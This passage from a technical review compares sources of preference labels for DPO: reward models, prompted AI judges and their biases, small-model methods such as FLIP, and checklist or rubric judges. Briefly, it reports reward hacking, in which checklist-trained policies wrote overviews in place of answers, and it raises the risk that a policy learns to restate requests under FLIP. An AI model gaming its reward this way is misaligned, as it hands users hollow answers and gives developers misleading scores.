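Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, kept the plain single-score design and focused on the data. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs with help from search engines, code execution and other AI models. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model, found the human-checked pairs that it ranked wrongly, and retrieved similar unchecked pairs. A group of large language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with human-labelled examples in their prompts. Eight rounds of this produced about a million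 pairs.

In the second stage, the best reward model so far and another trained only on human-checked labels filtered the remaining pairs. Language models settled some of the disagreements, and 26 million pairs were left. People who reviewed a sample agreed with 86% of the labels the two reward models had kept and 92% of their reversals. When an experimental 8-billion-parameter version also trained on discarded pairs with reversed labels, its average over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

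Quantity alone did little. In an earlier version of the project, 12 million extra pairs without curation barely changed the benchmark average, while 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. The table gives scores that Liu and colleagues report for their own and other models. (ArmoRM's 89.0 above also counts a group of older test sets.)

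| Reward source | Parameters | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 8B | 90.4 | 66.5 | 67.4 |
| Older Skywork model (Gemma 2) | 27B | 94.3 | 75.3 | 71.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3) | 1.7B | 90.3 | 68.3 | 75.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.2) | 3B | 93.0 | 74.7 | 77.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1) | 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 85.8 |
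| GPT-4o as a prompted judge | not public | 86.7 | 64.9 | 70.4 |

TinyRM, from *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025), is smaller still. It is built on ModernBERT, a network of about 400 million parameters that reads text in both directions and was first trained to fill in missing words. The prompt contains both answers and ends with a sentence naming the better option, with the option's number left blank for the network to fill in. Pan trained three specialist versions, which scored 78.8 on RewardBench's chat pairs, 91.2 on reasoning and 89.3 on safety, for an average of 86.4. A single network trained on all three kinds of data scored only 75.6.

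Reaching the 86.4 average therefore takes three networks and a way to tell which one suits a prompt. That average also can't be compared directly with the scores in the table, because the official test has reward models score each answer without seeing the other. TinyRM compares answers in pairs, so labelling four answers takes six comparisons instead of four readings, and there is no score to filter by. It is weakest in chat, where developers most often use DPO. First training the network on conversations raised its chat score to 83.9.

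### Does a higher benchmark score mean a better policy?

The most direct evidence for DPO is the AIR comparison mentioned earlier, in which He and colleagues trained one policy on a prompted judge's labels and another on a reward model's. The policy trained on the judge's labels scored 1.4 points higher and did better on every benchmark. The reward model was the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model in the table, which had the top RewardBench score at the time (94.3), and the judge was Llama 3.1 70B (84.0). Each scored four answers per prompt.

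The comparison covers only one reward model and one judge, and the judge has 2.6 times as many parameters. Most of the benchmarks use an AI judge, which may have favoured the judge-trained policy, but that policy also led on LiveBench and the Eurus suite, which mostly check answers against known solutions. The two sets of pairs may differ in more than their labels, because the judge's whole-number scores often tie, while a reward model's decimal scores almost never do.

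Other benchmarks suggest that RewardBench overstated the reward model's advantage. The Skywork model leads GPT-4o by 7.6 points on RewardBench, but on the other six benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used, it averages 67.4 and GPT-4o averages 67.7. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* is closer to AIR's comparison. It pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, on tasks where a program can check correctness. An earlier version of the Skywork model picked the correct answer 56% of the time, while Llama 3.1 70B picked it 59% or 63% of the time, depending on its prompt. That ranking, unlike the one on RewardBench, matches the ranking of the policies in AIR.

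Part of the problem is that developers have trained and selected reward models with RewardBench in mind. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data, and that gains above a score of about 80 often brought no improvement elsewhere. They also used four reward models to train two policies by reinforcement learning, and measured the policies' average score on four chat benchmarks.

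| Reward model used in training | RewardBench | Average of seven benchmarks | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | | | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Older Skywork, 8B | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older Skywork, 27B | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4B | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

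The first and third reward models differ by only 0.3 points on RewardBench, but the policies trained with them differ by 6.6 points in one case and 4.3 in the other. The average of seven benchmarks ranks all four reward models correctly for both policies. This is weak evidence for testing reward models more broadly, because it comes from only four models, all from one company.

Earlier work had found that a reward model's benchmark score was only loosely connected to the performance of the policy trained with it. In 2024, Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO, using reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback. The smaller reward model scored 61.0 on RewardBench and the larger scored 73.6. Using the larger one raised the policy's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 53% to 58%, but raised its average over all tests only from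 62.2 to 62.8. A third reward model, trained on more varied data, had the highest RewardBench score (79.8) but produced the policy with the lowest average (61.6).

RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model picks the best of several answers, but they are less reliable for predicting PPO results. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from the same 8-billion-parameter model, and the quality of the picks had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. They also used 17 reward models for PPO. The policy started at 54.1 and reached roughly 60 with any suitable reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2, so a higher score within that range made little difference.

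Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These had been trained from a different starting model than the policy, or on different prompts than those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

### Why the size of the scores matters less for DPO

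Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain why even a perfectly accurate reward model can be slow to improve a policy in reinforcement learning. PPO and similar methods shift the policy towards answers that score above its own average. If nearly all the answers it is likely to write get nearly the same score, there is almost nothing to push it in any direction. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, which is half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers y and y′ sampled from the policy:

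Var = ½ · average of (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))².

"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to Var^(−1/3), where Var is the variance of the reward model's scores across the policy's answers. Suppose a policy writes a good and a bad answer equally often. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, for a variance of 0.16, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49, for a variance of 0.0001. Both rank the answers correctly, but the lower bound on training time is about 12 times as high with the second model.

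In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and trained Pythia 2.8B against several imperfect reward models. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The true reward rose more slowly with this perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones that had larger gaps. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. A measure combining the two had the highest correlation, 0.94. Accuracy mattered more in longer training because the policy could eventually exploit an inaccurate model's errors.

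The slowdown should not occur in DPO, because DPO uses only the order of the scores. The perfectly accurate model that did poorly in this experiment would therefore be an ideal labeller for DPO. Razin and colleagues prove a similar result, that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for picking the best of several answers, but they leave DPO to future work.

Ignoring the gaps also has a drawback. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers 0.01 higher, the difference barely affects reinforcement learning, but DPO treats it like any other preference. RewardBench 2 tests for such arbitrary preferences with questions that have several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and keeps the right answers' scores close together. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 81.2 on these questions at 8 billion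 parameters but only 34.0 at 0.6 billion.

Reinforcement learning also exposes a reward model to more unfamiliar text, because the policy can drift towards answers that the reward model scores wrongly. In single-round DPO, the reward model scores a fixed set of answers before training starts. The match between reward model and policy may therefore matter less in single-round DPO than it did for Malik and colleagues, who tested it only with PPO.

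### Characteristic errors

Style can outweigh correctness in a reward model's scores. RM-Bench pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one and varies how polished each looks. In its hard setting, the incorrect answer looks more polished. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model from AIR's comparison ranked 88.9% of pairs correctly in the easy setting and 42.1% in the hard one, which is worse than guessing. ArmoRM fell from 80.4% to 55.8%. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 fell from 97.0% to 86.5%, and the 0.6-billion-parameter version fell from 90.3% to 54.8%.

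*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that a rule based on length alone picked the correct answer 46% of the time, and only 31% in coding. Yet most of ArmoRM's ratings rose with its rating for verbosity. Its developers therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the other ratings, choosing the multiple that made the correlation zero on UltraFeedback. The correction may not hold for answers that differ from UltraFeedback's. A developer can check this by measuring how often the longer answer wins among newly labelled pairs.

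Reward models can also be sensitive to small changes in wording. Malik and colleagues write of their "surprising brittleness" and cite a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, whose benchmark includes typing errors. Reward models can also misjudge whether an answer follows exact instructions. When one of four answers follows a rule such as avoiding the letter "u", the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model picks it 37.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A program can check many such rules more reliably.

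Answers unlike the reward model's training data are a particular problem for on-policy DPO. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on UltraFeedback's answers, which other models wrote. It ranked 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy, so it would mislabel about two in five of the policy's pairs. Replacing half of the training pairs with labelled pairs from the policy raised accuracy on the policy's pairs to 64.0% and lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs only to 75.8%. To get this improvement, a developer first needs another reward source to label the policy's answers.

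## How well does a prompted AI judge label pairs?

An AI judge needs no preference data of its own. Its prompt contains the user's request, one or more answers and an instruction to grade them. Changing the criteria only takes a new prompt, whereas a reward model would need new training data. However, the labels depend on the judge model and the wording of the prompt.

### Scoring one answer or comparing two

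In pointwise judging, the judge reads one answer at a time and scores it. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which documents a family of Japanese language models, describes using gpt-oss-120b to score every sampled answer from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one. For most prompts, the developers keep the pair only if the best answer scores above 6 and the two scores differ by at least 2.

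In pairwise judging, the model reads two answers together and picks the better one. Scoring eight answers separately takes eight calls to the judge, but comparing every pair in both orders takes 56. A knockout tournament needs fewer comparisons, only 15 to find the best of 16 answers, but it doesn't rank the answers that lose early.

Pairwise verdicts can also contradict each other. A judge may prefer A to B and B to C, but not A to C, which can't happen with scores. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found such contradictions in 10.8% of UltraFeedback samples with Llama 3 8B as the judge and 7.6% with the 70B version. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) uses these cycles to locate random errors, because at least one verdict in a cycle must be wrong. The paper also gives the main argument for pairwise judging, that a direct comparison can pick up differences too fine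 to change a score.

When two answers are equally good, pointwise judging often gives them the same score, and the developer then drops the pair. Pairwise judging usually picks a winner. Tripathi and colleagues tested both methods on answers that followed the same formatting instructions equally well, which a program confirmed. Four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters gave the two answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. When the models compared the answers directly and could choose "tie", they did so in only 2% to 7% of cases. Pairwise judging therefore yields more labels from the same answers, but many of the extra labels reflect something other than quality.

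Too many tied grades waste answers that the developer has already generated and scored. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) found that Qwen2 72B gave the top grade far too often when it rated the quality of prompts, while Llama 3.3 70B spread its grades more evenly. A judge that graded answers as Qwen2 72B graded prompts would leave few pairs to train on.

One way to avoid ties is to average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it. If a judge gives 60% to an 8 and 40% to a 7, the score is 7.6. When He and colleagues tried this, the trained policy scored 1.4 points lower than one trained using the judge's most probable score. Averaging five sampled scores did even worse. Part of the reason may be that fractional scores turn near-ties into labels.

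### UltraFeedback's method

A lot of later work copies how Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*. They collected about 64,000 prompts and, for each one, drew four models at random from a pool of 17 to answer it. The pool included models of different sizes from the same family, so that the same writing style would appear in both good and bad answers. This reduces the risk that a policy learns to recognise the chosen answer by which model wrote it.

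GPT-4 then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The prompt described what each score meant and required a written reason for each rating. It also contained all four answers, to keep the standard consistent between them. UltraFeedback combines the two methods, since the judge scores each answer separately but can compare it with the others.

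Developers usually average the ratings to turn them into pairs. *Tulu 3* (2024) uses the same four aspects with GPT-4o as the judge. The answer with the highest mean is chosen, and the rejected answer is picked at random from those with a lower mean. If answer A gets 5, 4, 4 and 5, and answer B gets 4, 4, 3 and 5, their means are 4.5 and 4.0, so A is chosen. Ties are less common than with a single rating, because four ratings have 17 possible means and a single rating has only five possible values. The average gives a point of truthfulness the same weight as a point of helpfulness, which may not be what the developer wants.

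Cui and colleagues recommend having the judge rate separate aspects of each answer and see all the answers together. As evidence, they compare a reward model trained on these aspect ratings with one trained on a single overall score for each answer. Averaged over four sets of human preferences, the model trained on aspect ratings agreed with people on 71.0% of pairs and the other on 69.9%, with most of the difference coming from one set. GPT-4 saw all the answers together when it rated aspects but only one at a time when it gave overall scores, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of rating aspects from the effect of showing the answers together.

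### Six prompts for the same judge

He et al. tested the judge's instructions more directly, by training a policy on the labels that each set produced. Llama 3.1 70B scored four answers per prompt from 0 to 9 under six sets of instructions. The prompts, the number of pairs and the DPO settings stayed the same. The table gives the average over five benchmarks and the results on two of them: Arena-Hard, which relies on an AI judge, and LiveBench, which doesn't.

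| What the judge reads and writes | Average | Arena-Hard | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Policy before preference training) | 34.03 | 13.8 | 24.3 |
| One answer, score only | 43.45 | 33.8 | 26.4 |
| Two answers, scores only | 41.47 | 31.9 | 24.8 |
| Two answers, general guidelines | 41.30 | 31.8 | 23.5 |
| Two answers, explanation first | 41.75 | 32.7 | 23.8 |
| Two answers, guidelines and explanation | 41.23 | 31.9 | 22.9 |
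| Two answers, fine-grained questions and explanation | 40.33 | 29.6 | 23.8 |

The simplest prompt did best on every benchmark. It also had the highest average when He and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5 72B as the judge (1.5 points ahead of the next best) and again with prompts from UltraFeedback (0.7 points ahead). The differences among the first four two-answer prompts are too small to interpret. Asking for an explanation raised the average slightly in two of the three tests and lowered it in the third.

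He and colleagues suggest that two answers overload the judge's context and that detailed guidelines restrict its judgment, but their experiment doesn't test either hypothesis. Only one of the six prompts shows a single answer, so the experiment can't show whether guidelines or explanations would help or harm pointwise scoring. The two-answer prompts ask for a score for each answer, whereas ordinary pairwise judging asks for a verdict. The result is therefore evidence against showing the judge two answers at once, but not against every kind of comparison.

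A simpler possible explanation for the poor result with fine-grained questions is that the questions missed what mattered. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than the judge, wrote four to seven yes/no questions for each prompt, and the judge was instructed to base its score on how many it answered with "yes". Its scores would therefore miss anything important that the questions left out. Better criteria might give a different result, which the next section discusses.

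Some evidence suggests that extra instructions can make a judge worse. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested several models as judges of AI agents' work, with and without the document of rules the agents had to follow. The document barely changed the weaker judges' results, but it made the strongest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, so strict that its score on one measure, checked against human labels, fell from 0.74 to 0.58. However, grading agents' work is very different from comparing chat answers.

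A better-tested explanation for AIR's result is that direct comparison makes the judge more sensitive to superficial differences. Tripathi and colleagues first recorded which of two answers a judge preferred. They then had another model make the losing answer more assertive, wordy or flattering without changing its facts, and ran the judge again.

| Judge | Preference reversed, pointwise | Preference reversed, pairwise |
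|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% |

The larger judges were no more resistant to assertive wording than the smaller ones. Some reversals may have been reasonable, since a rewritten answer can be clearer as well as more assertive. But the same weakness appeared where a program could check which answer was better. When an answer that broke one or two of three formatting rules sounded more assertive, the judges' accuracy fell sharply in direct comparisons but hardly changed in pointwise scoring. Tripathi and colleagues did not train a policy on these labels, so the link to AIR's result is an inference.

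### Position, length and self-preference

More data can make up for a judge's random errors but not for its biases. *RAR^2* (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash each grade the same 100 answers four times, and none was fully stable. Even a fully stable judge could be wrong, because it may repeat the same bias every time.

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. Developers measure it by running each comparison twice, with the order swapped. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) reports that a judge gave the same verdict in both orders for 79.5% to 83.3% of pairs. The developers kept only those pairs, 307 out of 382, and used 240 for DPO and held back 67. Developers can also correct for position bias by adding up the judge's probabilities for each verdict over the two orders, which keeps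 every pair but can leave some with only a weak preference.

Position bias can cause random or systematic errors, depending on how the developer orders the answers. Suppose the verdict depends on the order in 20% of pairs. If the developer runs each comparison once and shuffles the answers, the labels for those pairs are effectively random, so about 10% of all labels are wrong. But if the policy's own answer always comes first, the judge systematically favours or penalises the policy's answers. Shuffling removes the systematic error without extra judge calls. Running each comparison in both orders removes most of the random error but doubles the number of calls.

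The size of position bias varies with the model and the task. Tripathi and colleagues left GPT models out of their study partly because of their strong position bias. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro had to match a text to one of four annotators, and changing the order of the options had only a small effect. Developers can measure position bias in their own judge by swapping the order in only a few hundred pairs.

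Verbosity bias is harder to correct, because swapping the answers' order doesn't change which one is longer. When Geng and colleagues replaced labels based on model size with GPT-4o's verdicts on the same answers, the trained policy's answers became about 200 characters longer. They think this explains the policy's lower length-controlled win rate. Tripathi and colleagues told the judges in their formatting test to ignore length, but the smaller judges still often chose the wordier of two equally compliant answers.

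Filtering pairs by length works with any judge. LLM-jp-4's developers drop any pair in which one answer has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. The remaining labels can still favour longer answers, but the policy sees no pairs with extreme differences in length. Choosing another judge may also help. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found a length bias in three, but not in a Skywork model. It warns that judges with the same accuracy against human labels can still differ in such biases, so policies trained on their labels may behave differently.

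Self-preference bias means a judge favours its own answers or those of related models. UltraFeedback is at risk because GPT-4 wrote some of the answers it later scored. The usual correction is to use a judge from a different model family. For example, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) avoids Qwen3 as its reference judge because it fine-tunes other judges from Qwen3. This choice is a precaution and does not measure the bias. The risk is greatest when the judge compares answers from related models with answers from unrelated ones. It is much smaller when both answers come from the same policy, since any preference for that policy's style applies to both.

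### How strong must the judge be?

*Tulu 3* (2024) made the first careful comparison of judges. It had five judges label the same answers to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then trained a policy on each set of labels.

| Judge | Average of 12 tests | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 60.4 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 59.9 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 60.1 | 21.4 |
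| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 58.2 | 18.6 |

The averages across the 12 tests span only 0.7 points, and labels from GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, gave an average within 0.4 points of the best. The weakest judge's labels lowered scores more on the two tests of following instructions, by about two or three points. Many of the 12 tests measure knowledge or mathematics, which preference labels hardly change, so the average understates the differences between judges.

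AIR reports similar results for two judges of about the same size. With the plain one-answer prompt, policies trained on labels from Llama 3.1 70B averaged 43.45, and those trained on labels from Qwen2.5 72B averaged 43.42. But the Qwen labels led to a better score on Arena-Hard (37.2 against 33.8) and a worse one on MT-Bench.

A specialised judge can label pairs better than a larger general one. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to judge, then used it and GPT-4o separately to run tournaments between 16 answers from the policy. DPO on the smaller judge's labels gave a better policy on AlignBench, although GPT-4o also did the final scoring and might have been expected to favour the policy trained on its own labels.

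The most recent comparison, by Oh and colleagues, used three sizes of GPT-5 to label pairs for training Qwen2.5 7B with online DPO and random selection. The trained policies won 54.7% of comparisons with their starting point when GPT-5 was the judge, 58.1% with GPT-5 mini and 53.4% with GPT-5 nano. Each judge evaluated the policy trained on its own labels, so these figures don't rank the judges. Accuracy on standard benchmarks is a better indication, and it changed by no more than about 0.3 points with any of the three, so even the smallest judge's labels did no measurable damage to general abilities.

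One likely reason is that capable judges rarely disagree when the criteria are clear. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) labelled 2,400 legal answers with gpt-oss-120b and then again with three other open models, using defined criteria such as correctness and faithfulness to the source. The new ratings favoured the same answer in 91.7% of pairs and reversed the preference in 1.2%. The remaining 7.1% presumably became ties or dropped out.

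AI judges disagree much more often on matters of taste. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), 21 models judged about 50,000 pairs, and two judges agreed 74.0% of the time on average. On the 11,524 pairs classed as subjective, they agreed only 49.8% of the time. A stronger judge may not help with such pairs. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested how well models predict people's preferences between two answers containing advertising, with ties allowed. The best of eight leading models scored 50.3, while Qwen3 8B reached 55.8 after training on human choices. For such preferences, a developer needs some labels from the intended users.

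### Small models as judges

Running the judge on the same hardware as a small policy would save money, but models this small judge poorly with ordinary prompting. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with 0.27 to 8 billion parameters on four parts of RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. On average, the models scored 17.3% when they rated each answer alone, 19.7% when they compared answers in pairs and 21.0% when they ranked all four answers together.

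OLMo 2 1B picked the right answer in only 1.7% of pairwise comparisons. This suggests that it usually failed to give a usable verdict, since poor judgment alone can't produce a score below chance. Ties may also have lowered the scores for single ratings. The low scores thus partly reflect the task format, not only the model's ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) also finds that weak judges contain more information than their verdicts show. It trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the judge's internal activations and a limited number of human labels. For the weakest quarter of judges, the probe raised accuracy from 50% (chance for a pair) to 65%. DPO on the probe's labels gave a better small policy than DPO on the verdicts, although the gain was small on answers from RewardBench 2.

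FLIP, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, needs no human labels. It uses the small model to write instead of to judge. The model reads only the answer and infers the instruction that most plausibly led to it. The answer's score is the overlap between the inferred and the original instruction, measured by F1, which for two texts is

F1 = 2 × (number of shared words) / (total number of words in both).

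If the prompt is "Name three rivers in France", the model might infer "List three major rivers in France" from a good answer. Four words appear in both instructions, so 8 of the 11 words match, and the score is 8/11, or 0.73. From an answer about Paris and Lyon, the model might infer "Describe the largest cities in France", which shares two words with the prompt and scores 4/11, or 0.36. The first answer therefore becomes the chosen one. Wang and colleagues argue that this method suits small models because they are better at producing text than at evaluating it.

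| Part of RewardBench 2 | Rating one answer | Comparing pairs | Ranking all four | FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 19.5 | 24.2 | 27.3 | 59.6 |
| Factual accuracy | 16.4 | 20.0 | 19.5 | 27.9 |
| Exact instructions | 12.2 | 17.2 | 18.0 | 23.3 |
| Mathematics | 21.2 | 17.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 |
| Average | 17.3 | 19.7 | 21.0 | 34.5 |

Almost all of FLIP's advantage over guessing comes from detecting off-topic answers. Its other three results are within three points of chance. This is expected because a wrong date or a calculation mistake usually doesn't change the instruction that FLIP infers. FLIP also scores far below trained reward models. The 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model scores 61.3 on the full benchmark, and although the scores aren't directly comparable, the gap is wide.

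When Wang and colleagues used FLIP in practice, it still did better than ordinary small judges at picking the best of 16 answers from the same model, which tend to be similar. It also did better as the reward for reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, which started at an average of 62.3 over five benchmarks. With Qwen3 1.7B as the reward source, ordinary rating raised the average to 63.5 and FLIP raised it to 64.6. With Qwen3 4B, ordinary rating raised it to 64.1 and FLIP to 64.9.

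Wang and colleagues did not test FLIP with DPO, and the method has two weaknesses as a source of preference data. A proper refusal of a harmful request may score low because it doesn't carry out the instruction, so safety prompts need another reward source. An answer that repeats the question can also score too high. FLIP remained more accurate than the ordinary judges when they inserted a paraphrase of the instruction into a bad answer, but a policy trained for many steps could learn to restate every request.

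A small model can be trained to judge pairs instead of being prompted. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) added a scoring layer to models with at most 0.5 billion parameters and trained them on 30% of a set of human preferences. These reward models then labelled the remaining pairs for training policies of up to 7 billion parameters. According to a separate reward model, policies trained on only the 30% of those pairs with the largest score gaps were better than policies trained on human labels for all of them. Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but the contrast with the below-chance results for prompting suggests that small models judge poorly when prompted mainly because they lack training for the task.

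## Do rubrics and checklists improve the labels?

A rubric judge answers narrow questions, such as "does the answer name a source?", which should be easier to answer reliably than "which answer is better?". Yet in the AIR experiments, policies did worse when the judge's prompt contained detailed guidelines or fine-grained questions. Other researchers have improved a judge's labels with a checklist, and their results suggest that how the criteria are written matters a great deal.

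### One instruction through the checklist method

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, call their method Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), though it trains the policy with DPO. They applied it to 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations with chatbots.

One of these instructions is to write a sentence with the word "dense". Four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters write answers of varying quality. Qwen2.5 72B then reads these answers and lists the ways an answer could fail, as yes/no questions with weights from 0 to 100. For this instruction, the questions are whether the text contains "dense" (weight 100) and whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence (weight 75). Every checklist also includes the same criterion with a weight of 100, which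 is whether the answer addresses the request directly, without off-topic material, and in a suitable tone.

The policy, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, then writes two new answers. The 72B model scores each answer on each item 25 times, from 0 to 100, to average out random variation. If a short program can check an item exactly, the program returns 0 or 100, and the item's score is the mean of that result and the 72B model's score.

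Suppose answer A uses "dense" correctly, while answer B is a good sentence that contains only "densely". A program that searches for the letters "dense" would accept both, but the judge would distinguish between them.

| Checklist item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the word "dense" | 100 | (100 + 96) / 2 = 98 | (100 + 20) / 2 = 60 |
| Coherent and grammatical | 75 | 90 | 94 |
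| Universal criterion | 100 | 85 | 81 |
| Weighted average | | 91.1 | 76.9 |

Answer A's score is (100 × 98 + 75 × 90 + 100 × 85) / 275 = 91.1, so A becomes the chosen answer. Programs made similar mistakes in practice. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, a program accepted a garbled mixture of languages as Spanish, while the judge gave the garbled text 0 on the checklist. Without a checklist, the same judge gave 100 to both the garbled text and a perfect translation.

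In the last step, the developers keep the 40% of pairs whose answers differ most on any single item. The largest such difference in the example is 38. Selecting pairs by overall score worked about equally well, but results fell sharply when they kept only the 10% with the largest differences. This fits AIR's finding that very large gaps make poor training pairs.

### Which parts of the method matter?

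Viswanathan and colleagues tested variants of the method on FollowBench, which gives models requests with up to five added constraints. Its hard satisfaction rate is the share of answers that meet every constraint.

| Labelling method | Hard satisfaction rate |
|---|---|
| None (policy before preference training) | 71.4 |
| Same judge, one overall score | 70.3 |
| Checklist from the instruction alone | 72.8 |
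| Checklist from drafts, programs only | 73.6 |
| Checklist from drafts, judge only | 73.8 |
| Checklist from drafts, judge and programs | 75.3 |

The best evidence for the checklist itself is the difference between 70.3 and 73.8, because both figures come from the same judge with a nearly identical prompt and 25 scores per question, and neither involves programs. However, FollowBench suits the method because it tests the kind of explicit requirement that a checklist spells out.

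Checklists were more useful when they were written from draft answers. Policies trained with checklists written from the instruction alone did slightly worse than the starting policy on all four of IFEval's measures. Such a checklist may just repeat the instruction, while drafts show how answers fail. In a manual comparison on 50 instructions, the researchers preferred the checklist from drafts in 56% of cases and the instruction-only checklist in 38%. The largest difference was in how often each item covered only one requirement (90% with drafts, 68% without).

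The evidence for programs is weaker. Adding them raised the overall rate by 1.5 points but lowered it for format constraints, from 68.7 to 64.0, although programs are best at checking format. The gain came from constraints on content, where the rate rose from 55.2 to 66.4. When Viswanathan and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, adding programs lowered the overall rate from 55.3 to 51.7.

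The universal criterion was added after an early case of reward hacking. Policies trained on checklists alone sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, presumably because an overview can touch on every item. The paper does not report how much the criterion helped.

Labelling takes most of the computing time. Grading took 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs, whereas training a policy on the resulting pairs took about three hours on the same GPUs. Reducing the number of scores per item from 25 to five cut grading to 40 hours. Results on IFEval and InFoBench, another test of following instructions, hardly changed, but gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

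### Training models to write and apply rubrics

A smaller model trained for the task can replace the 72B judge. RubricRM combines a rubric generator that reads the prompt with a judge that compares two answers using the rubric. According to Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, both learn only by supervised fine-tuning on example rubrics and judgments. This training doesn't directly reward a rubric for leading to the right verdict.

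Xu and colleagues add that reward in their own system, Rubric-ARM, which trains two 8-billion-parameter models, a rubric generator and a judge, on preference pairs. They first train the judge with fixed rubrics, rewarding it whenever it picks the preferred answer. They then keep the judge fixed and train the generator, rewarding it whenever its rubric leads the judge to the preferred answer. They alternate these phases because training both models at once would keep changing what each has to learn.

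Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, use the same alternation for a judge that reads one answer at a time. Preference pairs don't include a correct score for each answer, so the judge scores each answer several times. A score for the preferred answer is rewarded if it exceeds the other answer's average, and a score for the other answer is rewarded if it falls below the preferred answer's average. The generator is also penalized for long or repetitive rubrics. For DPO, Jiang and colleagues pair the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one.

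Rubric-ARROW also addresses ties, which are common when every criterion is a yes or no. It replaces each verdict with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". Suppose two answers pass the same two equally weighted criteria. If the judge gives "true" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 for the first answer, and 0.95 and 0.60 for the second, the differences average 0.85 and 0.55, so the first answer wins.

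How well these margins reflect quality depends on the test. Using them to break ties on InfoBench identified the better answer in 98 of 140 cases, compared with 63 for random probabilities. On IFBench, the judge's confidence was no better than random at breaking ties, with 68 correct out of 115 compared with 67.

### Finding the differences before writing the criteria

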